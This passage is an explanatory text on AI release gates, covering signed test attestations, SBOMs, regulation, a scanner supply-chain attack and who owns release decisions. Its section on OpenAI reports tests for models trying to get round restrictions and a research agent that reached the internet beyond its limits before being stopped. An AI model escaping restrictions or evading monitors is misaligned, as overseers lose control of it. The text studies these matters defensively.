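A pass or an override applies to one artifact, but that artifact can change within minutes of the decision. Suppose the invented bank's release 212 is live after passing all four groups of safety tests. An engineer then corrects a sentence in the prompt on the live server, an automatic update replaces a software library, and a colleague adds a new fee schedule to the policy documents. The bank is now running an untested assistant under release 212's name and test results. The provider may have changed the model as well.

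Everyone involved may have meant well, so the bank can't rely on people to notice or report such changes. It needs an automatic check that the parts in live use are the ones the gate tested. Software security methods for this work well for files the bank holds, but less well for a model it rents.

### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters. It turns the word "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with that hash. Two people can therefore check that they have the same 100-gigabyte file by comparing 64 characters.

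A model usually consists of many files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the usual solution, a manifest that lists the path and hash of every file. Hashing the manifest then gives one value for the whole model. Leaving out the paths, for files $f_1$ to $f_k$ and a hash function $h$, that value is

$$H = h\big(h(f_1)\,\|\,h(f_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,h(f_k)\big)$$

where $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. If anyone changes a single character in any file, $H$ changes too, and the manifest shows which file is different. The bank can treat its prompt, tools, policy documents, settings and software libraries in the same way.

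A hash doesn't show who produced a file. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) makes this point about checksums, the hashes that download sites publish beside their files. An attacker who can replace a file on such a site can often replace its checksum too.

A digital signature links the hash to a signer, who holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (Kalu, Singla and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The signer hashes the software, encrypts the hash with the private key and attaches the result. The recipient decrypts the hash with the public key and compares it with a fresh hash of the software. If the two match, the software has not changed since the holder of the private key signed it.

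Anyone who steals a private key can sign as its owner, and companies find it hard to keep a key safe for years. Keyless signing avoids this by having the signer log in through an identity provider, such as a company's login service, and use a short-lived key for each signature. The recipient also checks that the key belonged to the expected identity. At the bank, that identity could belong to the gate's own job in the pipeline, so no engineer could sign on its behalf.

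An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact. The open-source framework in-toto has a common format for such statements, consisting of a subject (the artifact's hash) and a claim about the artifact, such as that it came from certain source code or passed a certain test suite. Because the signature covers both the hash and the claim, nobody can attach release 212's test result to release 213.

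### From a test run to a release

With these tools, the bank can connect its gate to its live service in four steps:

1. The pipeline freezes the artifact and computes its hash.
2. The gate runs the suite on exactly those files.
3. A separate job signs a statement that contains the hash, the suite version and the verdict.
4. The deployment system hashes the files it is about to start, and refuses to start them without a valid statement for that hash.

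The content of the statement might look like this:

```
artifact:        hash of prompt, tools, policy documents,
                 settings and libraries
model:           provider's version name
suite:           hash of the 800 cases and scoring rules
thresholds:      hash of the rule file
judge:           exact version
verdict:         passed
failures:        0, 1, 2 and 0 in the four groups
attempts:        1
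signed by:       release-gate job
```

The suite and threshold hashes matter as much as the artifact hash, because without them someone could run ten easy cases and get a genuine signature on the pass. The number of attempts shows whether the team reran the suite until it passed. If the bank overrides a failed check, the approver signs a second statement with the same artifact hash and the name of that check, and the deployment system accepts the two together.

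If the deployment system can't find a statement or verify its signature, it should block the deployment. The bank should test this as it tests the gate, by submitting an artifact with no statement, one whose prompt was changed by a single word after the test, and one whose signed statement records a failed test. The system should refuse all three.

A check at the start of a release would not catch an engineer editing the prompt on the live server an hour later. The bank can forbid such edits, hash the live files every few minutes, and raise an alarm if they differ from the signed version. The policy documents are harder to manage because staff may update them daily, and every update creates a new artifact. The bank could collect the day's changes and test them together overnight, with overrides for urgent corrections.

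When the bank rolls back to the previous version, the deployment system should accept a statement for the test suite that was in force when that version first went live. The previous version has a valid statement only for that older suite, so requiring the current one would block the rollback when customers needed it. Because a signature remains valid after someone discovers a fault, the bank also needs a list of withdrawn versions that the system must always refuse.

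### SLSA, Sigstore and model signing

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for securing software from source code to release. It recommends a format for provenance, the record of how software was built and from what, and another for a summary of the checks that the software has passed. The current version, 1.2, reorganised the levels for source code, so that Level 2 now concerns history and provenance and Level 3 concerns continuous enforcement of technical controls. The startup Bashi AI, where a script switched off the approval rule for ten seconds, had a record of its changes but not continuous enforcement.

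A draft of SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* describes checking provenance by confirming that the software came from a trusted builder, checking the signature, and comparing the build's inputs with the expected ones. Any unrecognised input should cause the check to fail. The bank could use the same rule to block a release that contains an unexpected second prompt file, even if every expected file is correct.

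Sigstore, an open-source project for keyless signing, announced version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in *Taming the Wild West of ML*. The tool was developed with NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). OpenSSF designed its model-signing format, OMS, for models of any type and size. The format works with Sigstore, certificates or ordinary key pairs. According to *model-signing 1.1.1*, which describes a later version of the tool, each signature file contains an in-toto statement.

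Some publishers already sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models, though its *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and warns of changes that could break existing setups. These signatures let a customer confirm that a downloaded model is the one the publisher released, but they don't show how the model performed in the customer's tests.

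The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, divides model signing into three levels of maturity. A company first signs models as plain files, then records how they relate to other models and data, and finally adds structured attestations that software can check against a policy. A gate needs the third level. OpenSSF has described training data sources, model versions and compliance attributes as later additions to its format. In OpenSSF's July 2026 podcast *Signing the Future*, the head of its AI working group discusses extending signatures to datasets and agent workflows. For now, the bank would sign the model's files with the existing tool and sign the test result as a separate statement.

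### What a valid signature leaves open

A signed model can be unsafe. *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024), which supports signing, cautions that provenance "does not guarantee correctness nor security". *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports that US government staff at a 2025 meeting on software security drew a comparison with cooking, saying that someone with a clean kitchen can still make dangerous food.

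In an earlier example, the bank's suite missed half of all bad versions, and a version that passed still had about a 12% chance of being bad. Signing the test result doesn't change that chance, but it means the figure applies to the version customers are using. Without the signature, the version in service might not be the one the bank tested.

Identical files can also behave differently in different environments, as happened when server faults affected Anthropic's models in 2025. The bank can include its own server software and settings in the manifest, but not the provider's.

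### What a bill of materials adds

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries updated their guidance on what it should contain in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). For each component, the list gives the name, version, producer, licence, identifiers and hash, and the other components it depends on. It should also cover the components inside those components, at every layer. If a detail is missing, whoever made the list should state whether they don't know it or are withholding it.

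An SBOM is most useful after a release. Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in a library that reads PDF files. If the bank has an SBOM for every release, it can search them and learn within minutes whether the assistant uses that library, instead of having someone examine each system.

Ordinary SBOMs leave out much of what determines an assistant's behaviour. CISA's guidance allows them to omit files that aren't code, so the bank's list could be complete without the assistant's prompt. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, both have AI versions that can record a model's datasets and base model. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, objects that the formats document this history without cryptographic proof. If a supplier lists the wrong base model, the entry looks the same as a correct one.

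The most detailed official guidance on AI comes from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which published minimum elements for an AI SBOM in May. It sorts them into seven groups:

| Group | Examples of what it records |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Who made the list, when and with which tool |
| The system as a whole | Components, data flows, intended use |
| Models | Version, hash, training methods, earlier models it came from |
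| Datasets | Origin, hash, licence, whether they contain personal data |
| Infrastructure | Supporting software and hardware |
| Security | Controls, certifications, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | Security measurements, uptime, response time |

The guidance is voluntary, and the working group states that an AI SBOM "by itself is not sufficient" to improve security. In its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects the guidance to change as the technology does. The guidance has no separate element for a system's prompt, so the bank would have to add one. Its performance group can include test scores, but recording a score there doesn't stop a release.

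A component with a known flaw isn't always dangerous. The flaw in the PDF library might affect only password-protected files, which the assistant never opens. A supplier can explain this in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) document, which gives each flaw one of four statuses. *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) lists them as not affected, affected, fixed and under investigation. A gate that checks for flawed components can use these statuses to avoid blocking releases over flaws that don't affect them.

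A "not affected" status works like an exception to a check and has the same weaknesses. Hamer and colleagues' participants traced VEX to a large supplier that wanted to reduce its customer support costs, so those who issue the status may benefit from reporting "not affected". The status can also become outdated. If the bank later lets customers upload password-protected bank statements, the flaw in the PDF library will affect the assistant. The bank should record the reason for each "not affected" status and check it again when the assistant gains a new function.

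### Documents that nobody read

Software companies have had several years to try software bills of materials (SBOMs), and their low adoption is a warning for AI. For *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption*, Williams and Migues (2025) interviewed 61 people at nine companies in 2022 and 2023. They scored each company's adoption of 73 security tasks from 0 (not started) to 1 (fully in place), with 0.25 for a first trial. The companies averaged 0.97 for automated security scans, 0.19 for delivering SBOMs to customers and 0.03 for using SBOMs from others.

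With nine companies scored in steps of 0.25, an average of 0.03 means that one company had begun to use SBOMs and the other eight had not. Williams and Migues chose these companies for their serious work on supply-chain security, so ordinary companies were probably no further ahead. Some interviewees may still have regarded attestations and SBOMs as compliance "checkboxes". The interviews are over three years old, and use may have grown since.

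The quality of the lists is also in dispute. According to CISA's guidance, tools have improved enough since 2021 for recipients to expect accurate data. But *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) tested six tools on 3,287 software projects, producing 55,444 SBOMs, and found that agreement between tools about which packages a project contained was as low as 8–13%. Fewer than 20% of package licences were correct, and a tool's results often differed from those of its earlier versions.

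Two lists with so little in common can't both be reliable records of a project's contents, though the disagreement doesn't show which tool is wrong. The study is stronger evidence than CISA's general assessment because it measured what the tools produced. A company that wants to rely on an SBOM should first test its tool on a system whose components it already knows.

Signing has also been patchy. Kalu and colleagues cite a study that found signed releases for at most 0.5% of the packages in npm and PyPI, two large public software collections. They also cite research that about a quarter of publicly reported supply-chain attacks from 2010 to 2021 exploited missing or faulty signing. The 18 security practitioners they interviewed, at 13 organisations, disagreed about how important signing is. The sample is small, and people who work in software security might be expected to value signing more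 than most. A signature protects recipients only if they verify it, because otherwise they won't notice when one is missing or forged.

VEX has had little use either. The 12 participants at Hamer and colleagues' meeting, who came from six US agencies, reported that companies rarely made VEX statements unless required to, partly because sharing information about flaws can create legal liability. They also said that some suppliers refused to provide SBOMs or sent incomplete ones. One participant had found SBOMs useful for identifying which components had changed between versions, which avoided a full analysis each time.

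When suppliers did produce these documents, often no decision depended on what was in them. The bank can avoid this by having its deployment system read every document it collects. If a release can go live with an SBOM that omits half its libraries, engineers have little reason to correct the list.

### Rules in the United States and the European Union

US policy has moved away from required documents. From 2022, federal agencies had to get software suppliers to attest on a form that they followed secure development practices. An executive order in January 2025 called for machine-readable attestations with technical evidence, but a later order withdrew that requirement. On January 23, 2026, the director of the White House budget office cancelled the rule behind the form, writing that the rule had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" (Vought, 2026, *Adopting a Risk-based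 Approach to Software and Hardware Security*).

Each agency now develops its own requirements (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, and they may ask for the common attestation form or a software bill of materials (SBOM). An agency that requires an SBOM for a cloud service should ask for one that covers the live environment.

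Vought's memo contains no evidence about the form's effects, but its criticism fits what Williams and Migues found. The agency staff at the 2025 meeting drew nearly the opposite conclusion, saying they had little power to make suppliers cooperate without a firm legal requirement. Both views can be partly right, because a requirement produces documents but doesn't make anyone use them. The form also described a supplier's general practices, so unlike the bank's signed test result, it could not show that a particular version had passed a particular test.

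The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of hardware and software products sold in the EU to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that, since September 11, 2026, manufacturers must also report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11 2026* (2026) notes that these reporting duties also cover products already on the market.

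Most of the Act's other obligations apply from December 11, 2027. The European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance in July 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but authorities will probably follow it. The 24-hour deadline may give manufacturers more reason to keep accurate SBOMs than the duty to have one on file, because an accurate list lets them find out much faster which of their products contain a flawed component.

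### When attackers target the gate

A gate is an attractive target because it runs automatically, often has access to passwords and keys, and can approve a release. In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, a free security scanner that many companies run in their pipelines. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, confirmed the attack in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026).

The attackers had obtained credentials in an earlier break-in. Aqua Security replaced credentials on March 1 but missed some, and on March 19 the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious release. They also redirected existing version labels to malicious code. Pipelines that selected the scanner by its label then ran that code, although nobody had changed the pipelines' own files. The code stole credentials and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

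The European Commission was one victim, having received the compromised scanner through normal updates. *European Commission cloud breach* (2026), by CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, concludes with high confidence that the attackers got into one of the Commission's cloud accounts through the compromised scanner. They took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content. The data may concern at least 29 other EU bodies.

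Another victim was LiteLLM, a software library that lets a program call models from many providers. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes on March 24. The company believes the attack began with the Trivy scanner in its pipeline. The attackers appear to have uploaded the packages straight to the public package index, so no check in LiteLLM's pipeline could have stopped them. A customer could have detected this only by requiring proof that the package came from that pipeline. LiteLLM has since started signing its container images, one of the ways it distributes the software.

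Customers who had pinned LiteLLM to a specific version were unaffected. For tools like Trivy, a version label isn't enough because attackers can point it at different code, and both Aqua Security and CERT-EU recommend selecting the exact code by its hash. The bank should do this for every tool its gate uses. It then has to update each hash manually, or its scanner will become outdated and miss newly discovered flaws.

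Some companies also wait between a day and several weeks before adopting a new version. A one-day wait would have avoided the malicious Trivy release of March 19 and the LiteLLM packages. It would not have helped with the redirected labels, which belonged to versions that had been available for much longer. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so the bank would need an exception for those.

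A pipeline that checked signatures could have blocked part of the attack, because the original code behind the redirected labels had valid signatures and the replacements had none. But the attackers published the malicious release through the project's own release system. If that system signs whatever it publishes, it would have given the malicious release a valid signature too.

The bank can limit the damage from a compromised tool by giving the test job no access to live systems, customer data or signing keys. A separate job that runs no outside software can sign the results. It would still sign a false pass if the compromised tool reported one, so the bank could rerun 40 randomly chosen cases on another system and compare the results. The same isolation also protects against a malicious model. People can't find harmful code by reading a model's weights, according to OpenSSF's podcast,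 so the code may run for the first time in the gate.

### Models that the customer cannot hash

The bank's provider keeps the model's weights on its own servers, so the bank has no hash for the most important part of the artifact. CISA and the G7 group advise recording such a value as unknown. The bank's signed statement uses the provider's version name in place of the hash. The statement proves that the bank tested a service with that name, but the bank has to trust that the provider still uses the name for the same model.

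A stronger method would have the provider sign each response together with the model version that produced it. Sharif's draft proposes this and states that no production system yet does it. The draft is one person's proposal and has no official standing. A signed response would show which version produced it, but not whether that version was safe.

For now, the bank can combine weaker protections by pinning a version, where the provider allows this, and logging any version identifier returned with each response. If the identifier changes when the bank hasn't changed its settings, the bank is using a different version from the one it tested. But the provider may also change the model or the system around it without changing the identifier.

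The bank can also require change notices in its contract. Microsoft gives two weeks' notice of a new default version, which is enough time to run the suite many times but may be too short to repair a prompt and complete a 30-day canary release. The bank should ask for notice of changes to safety filters and routing as well as to the model.

The bank needs scheduled retesting to catch changes that nobody announces. Its nightly run can use the same 800 cases as the release gate, but with a different alarm limit. Under the release rule, an unchanged model that fails 0.5% of cases in each group would trigger a false alarm about twice a week.

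If the alarm requires five failures in a group, the false-alarm rate is

$$1-\left(\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{200}{k}\,0.005^k\,0.995^{200-k}\right)^{4} \approx 1.4\%$$

or about five nights a year. If a silent change raises the rate of wrong card freezes to 3%, this alarm has a 72% chance of detecting it on the first night and a 92% chance within two nights. With 1,000 conversations about cards each day, 30 customers a day would have a card frozen wrongly in the meantime. Smaller changes take longer to find, so the bank should also add up the results over each week.

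A model can also change without failing more often. To detect this, the bank can compare each night's results with the original test using $D$, the share of cases in which two versions choose different types of outcome. It first runs the pinned version twice to measure how often results differ by chance. If those two runs differ on about 1% of cases and one night's run differs from the original test on 5%, the model has probably changed, and an engineer should read the 40 cases that differ.

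The signed statement for a hosted model should therefore expire. The bank could make it valid for 48 hours and renew it after each successful nightly run. If the statement lapses, the deployment system blocks new releases and alerts the engineer on call, but the assistant keeps running until someone decides to shut it down. An automatic shutdown would prevent customers from freezing stolen cards whenever the nightly run failed for an unrelated reason.

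If the bank detects that the provider has silently replaced the model, returning to release 212 would restore the bank's old prompt and settings, but they would run on the new model. To prepare for this, the bank can keep a second artifact ready that uses another provider's model and has passed the same suite. It could also run an openly released model on its own servers, where it can hash the weights and keep them for as long as it likes. Either option costs money every month for something the bank may never need, so it makes most sense for functions that customers can't do without, such as freezing a card.

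## Who owns the release decision

A signed test result proves which version passed and under which rule, but not who decided that the rule was strict enough or who has to explain the release if customers are harmed. The decision owner is the named person or body that answers for releasing an artifact. "Owning the gate" combines five powers that a company can give to different people, though it is often talked about as one job.

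### Five powers over a release

| Power | What its holder decides at the invented bank | How the holder could let a bad version through |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tests | Which 800 cases are in the suite | Leave out early repayment of loans |
| Setting the threshold | How many failures to allow in each group of 200 | Raise the limit before a difficult release |
| Running the gate | When the suite runs, with which judge and in which environment | Rerun the suite until it passes |
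| Granting overrides | Whether a failed version goes live anyway | Approve every request |
| Answering for harm | Whether the bank should take the risk at all | Accept a summary without asking what the tests missed |

A manager who has to answer for the harm a release causes must also have the power to stop that release. Without that power, the manager is only there to take the blame for harm they could not have prevented.

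The cost rule used earlier to set the threshold shows why it matters who holds these powers. With a false block at $10,000 and a false pass at $150,000, it allowed the bank a 6.25% chance of a bad version, or two failures in a group. But suppose the product head feels the whole cost of a delay, because a bonus depends on the launch date, and only a tenth of the cost of a false pass, because other departments handle the complaints. In thousands of dollars, that person's limit is

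$$\frac{10}{10+15} = 40\%$$

Three failures, which mean a 26% chance of a bad version, now look acceptable. A risk manager who gets blamed for every incident and never for a delay will be too strict instead. If that person counts the full $150,000 cost of an incident but only a tenth of the $10,000 cost of a delay, the highest acceptable chance of a bad version is 1/151, or about 0.7%, and even one failure is too many.

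The product head and the risk manager could both be honest and competent. If a version wrongly freezes cards in 3% of cases, the product head's rule would pass it about 15% of the time, compared with 6% under the bank's rule. The risk manager's rule, applied to all four groups, would block 98% of the versions that fail in only 0.5% of cases.

### Who could hold each power

| Possible holder | Advantage | Conflict of interest |
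|---|---|---|
| Development team | Knows where the assistant is likely to fail | Wants its own change released |
| Platform team, which maintains the pipeline | Can run every team's gate the same way | Gets credit for fast releases, which blocks interrupt |
| Independent risk or safety function | Has no stake in the launch date | Gets blamed for incidents but not for delays |
| Product head | Sees both the complaints and the cost of waiting | Has sales and launch targets |
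| Executive committee | Can accept or refuse a risk for the whole company | Feels commercial pressure too, and shares the decision so widely that nobody in particular answers for it |

Every candidate has a conflict of interest, but the bank can avoid giving any one of them two powers that together would let a bad version through unnoticed. For example, a development team that writes the tests but can't change the threshold has to ask someone else when its version fails. If the team could also change the threshold, it could pass the version without anyone outside the team learning of the failure.

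Renggli and colleagues built part of this separation into ease.ml/ci in 2019 by having different people supply the test set and submit models. They were addressing a statistical problem, that developers who know the test set can fit a model to it, but the separation also limits the effect of a developer's interest in passing.

*How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) recommends that the record of each privacy test include a "remediation owner", the severity of a failure, and the changes that require a new run. At the bank, the remediation owner would probably be an engineer, who shouldn't also decide whether the repair is good enough to release.

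An independent function also needs protection from the people whose releases it can block. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, executives who can reorganise a safety team have influence over it even if they never change a test result. The bank could have its risk function report to a board committee, which would have to agree before anyone cut the function's staff or replaced its head.

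### Rules for banks, high-risk AI and medical devices

The main US guidance on who should check a bank's models used to be a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced it on April 17. The new text keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. A junior analyst in a bank's risk department might have the expertise and independence but not the standing.

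The guidance recommends assigning clear responsibility for each activity and paying attention to conflicts between developers and validators. It judges the quality of validation by the rigour of the review and doesn't prescribe an organisation chart. Validation normally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use the model before validation if it tells the people affected about the limitations and adds controls, such as closer monitoring. This exception resembles the bank's override for its leak repair.

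However, the guidance would not apply to the bank's assistant, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote adds only that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for such systems. Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announces a planned request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

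A bank could reasonably apply the principles anyway, including the section on models from vendors. Under that section's recommendations, the bank or an outside party should validate a vendor's product and monitor its results, even though the bank may never see the vendor's code or data. The vendor can therefore supply its own test results, but it can't make the release decision for the bank.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to define their metrics and thresholds before testing, but it doesn't specify who should choose them. Article 17 requires providers to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff. For some high-risk uses, including credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the thresholds. Article 14 requires human oversight of systems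 in use, but it doesn't require a person to approve each release.

These duties probably wouldn't apply to the bank's assistant while it only answers questions and freezes cards, but they probably would if it assessed customers for loans. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied the duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses like credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A company should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to its system.

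The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise thresholds for updates to a medical device before the updates are made. Under a 2022 law, the device's maker can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. According to the FDA's guidance, first finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The testing methods include acceptance criteria. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new submission.

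For example, a company that plans to retrain software for finding fractures on X-rays might commit to releasing an update only if it detects at least 95% of fractures in a specified test and raises no more false alarms than before. If an update detects 94%, the company can't release it under the plan or lower the threshold to 93% on its own. The company writes the tests, runs them and releases the update, but it shares the power to set the threshold with the regulator.

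The plan works because it covers a narrow set of changes that the maker can describe in advance. Under a similar provision in the AI Act, systems that continue to learn don't need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified at the first one. The bank could write such a plan for updates to its policy documents, but it would find it much harder to write one for a provider's new model, because it doesn't know what the provider will change.

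### How OpenAI reviews its own models

AI developers have a harder release decision than the bank because they must judge a model that can do things no earlier model could. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outside users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

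The reviews consider different evidence because the risks change. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. Staff then use the model outside that isolation, where it can access the internet, internal messages and source code. Before allowing staff use, the company tests whether the model tries to get round restrictions and whether monitors can detect bad behaviour, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. Before public release, it runs more tests, reviews the alerts from staff use, and has outsiders test the most capable models, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Staff use therefore provides evidence for the public release decision, much as a canary release does, but it can also harm the staff.

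These reviews combine test thresholds with judgment, unlike the pass-fail gates described so far. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risks such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, sets in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous capability. But the company's conclusion also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The bank could also record such conditions with little effort, for example by writing that its approval lapses if the assistant gets a new tool.

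A judgement of this kind can take account of evidence that no threshold covers, but it also makes it easier for the people deciding to justify a release they want, so it matters who they are. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides the decision between three bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

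The group that studies the evidence most closely only advises, and the people who decide are also responsible for the company's revenue. This is normal in business, and it gives the decision to people who can be held accountable for all its effects. The board committee is the main check on this conflict of interest. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee twice formally requested model delays. It also asked for more information in many other cases. These requests show that the committee has used its power, but they don't show how often it should have.

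OpenAI's leadership has also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision is better evidence than a written policy because it had a commercial cost. By contrast, when OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update in 2025, it put good test results ahead of its testers' doubts.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also requires the company to take material updates to the framework to the board committee and publish them with its reasons within 30 days. Under this rule, a company that lowered a threshold to release one model would have to disclose the change publicly. The framework assigns legal compliance to OpenAI OpCo in the United States and OpenAI Ireland in the EU.

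Outsiders are also getting a larger role. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement has rules on disputes, disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. In *The AI control gap*, Vellante (2026) argues that the decision to call AI safe needs independent oversight with enforceable authority. Several technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29 that includes external assessment and board oversight, but Vellante objects that it creates no public authority that can impose penalties. The objection has merit, because an assessor who finds a problem but can't stop the release depends on someone else to act.

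A company also has to be able to stop a model quickly. On September 20, a research agent at OpenAI got limited access to the internet. Monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. Most of the delay came after a person knew about the problem, so a company should settle in advance who can order a model stopped without asking anyone. OpenAI's central control system now stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of such an order.

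### What companies say they do

Most companies don't build their own models, and VentureBeat's surveys give some idea of how they decide on releases. In July, VentureBeat (2026) reported that two-thirds of 157 companies let changes to AI agents be deployed on automated evaluation alone, or were working towards it. Only one in 20 fully trusted that evaluation.

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes an August survey of 140 respondents. Among those whose companies deploy autonomous agents, 56% already let certain changes go live on automated results alone or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

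The two months had different, self-selected respondents, so the apparent sudden loss of confidence may not be real. Plumb points out that the figure also fell from 88% to 61% among people with the final say on AI purchases, so a change in the number of such people doesn't explain the drop. Other differences between the two groups could explain it. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which is hard to believe if the same companies answered both times. The surveys are fair evidence that companies disagree about automatic release, but weak evidence that many changed their minds in August.

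Kota reports that 24% of respondents in October let agents make changes in live use without human review. The comparable August figure is 27%, the share of all respondents who already allowed this. With 140 respondents, a difference of three percentage points could easily be chance. The 56% from August isn't comparable because it included companies that only planned to allow this and left out those without autonomous agents.

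The figures for failures are harder to reconcile. In August, 61% of respondents whose companies test before release said that at least one agent or feature had passed testing and then failed a customer in the past year. In October, 42% reported that failures had slipped past testing, and about half of those failures reached customers. If that means half of the companies reporting failures had one reach customers, the October figure is about 21%.

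VentureBeat's surveys each cover the previous 12 months, so the August and October periods overlap by ten months. A real improvement could hardly explain the fall from 61% in August to 21% in October. The two surveys also had different questions and respondents. Kota gives a range of 42–52% for repeated surveys on failures after a pass, which doesn't include the August figure.

None of these percentages is a failure rate for releases, because a company with one failure in 500 releases counts the same as a company with five failures in five releases. Kota adds that respondents who allowed unreviewed changes reported far more failures that their tests missed. Human review might have prevented some of those failures, but companies that skip it may also release more often or take more risks in general.

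### The argument that a pass should be enough

Supporters of automatic release can argue from four premises:

1. The company has already judged how much risk to accept, and the threshold expresses that judgement.
2. The tests measure the risk well enough.
3. A person who looks at the same results will rarely make a better decision than the rule.
4. Waiting for that person has a cost.

The first premise is strong for the kinds of change the company had in mind when it set the threshold. A committee that spent a week choosing the limit on wrong card freezes probably made a better decision than a tired manager will on a Friday afternoon. The premise fails when a change introduces a risk the committee never considered. If the assistant gets a tool that transfers money, the old limit of two failures in 200 doesn't reflect any judgement about transfers.

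Whether the tests measure the risk well enough depends on the suite, and the surveys show that many companies have had a model fail after it passed. These failures alone don't refute the argument for automatic release, because a person might have approved the same versions. A reviewer who sees only the test report wouldn't know about a fault that the tests missed.

The third premise therefore holds for a reviewer who only reads the report, but not for one who brings new information, such as a sample of conversations from the canary deployment or word from the complaints department on what customers have been calling about. OpenAI's testers noticed something odd about the GPT-4o update because they used the model themselves.

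Delay is a real problem. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and managers. Half said the number of proposed changes per developer had risen by at least a quarter since they adopted AI coding tools, and 45% said code review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Reviewing code isn't the same as approving a release, and the survey's sponsor sells AI code review, but *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes similar pressure, citing a report from JetBrains, which makes programming tools.

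How much an approval delay matters depends on what the company is releasing. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes an October survey in which 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a live AI system in the past year and kept the application around it. Of these, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering work. A day's wait for approval adds little to a project of that length, but it accounts for nearly all the time needed to release a one-sentence prompt correction that takes ten minutes to write.

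### The argument for human approval

The opposite argument is that a person would notice some of the bad versions that pass the gate, would be able and willing to block them, and would prevent more harm than the delay causes. Its supporters usually add that somebody has to answer for a release, and that software can't.

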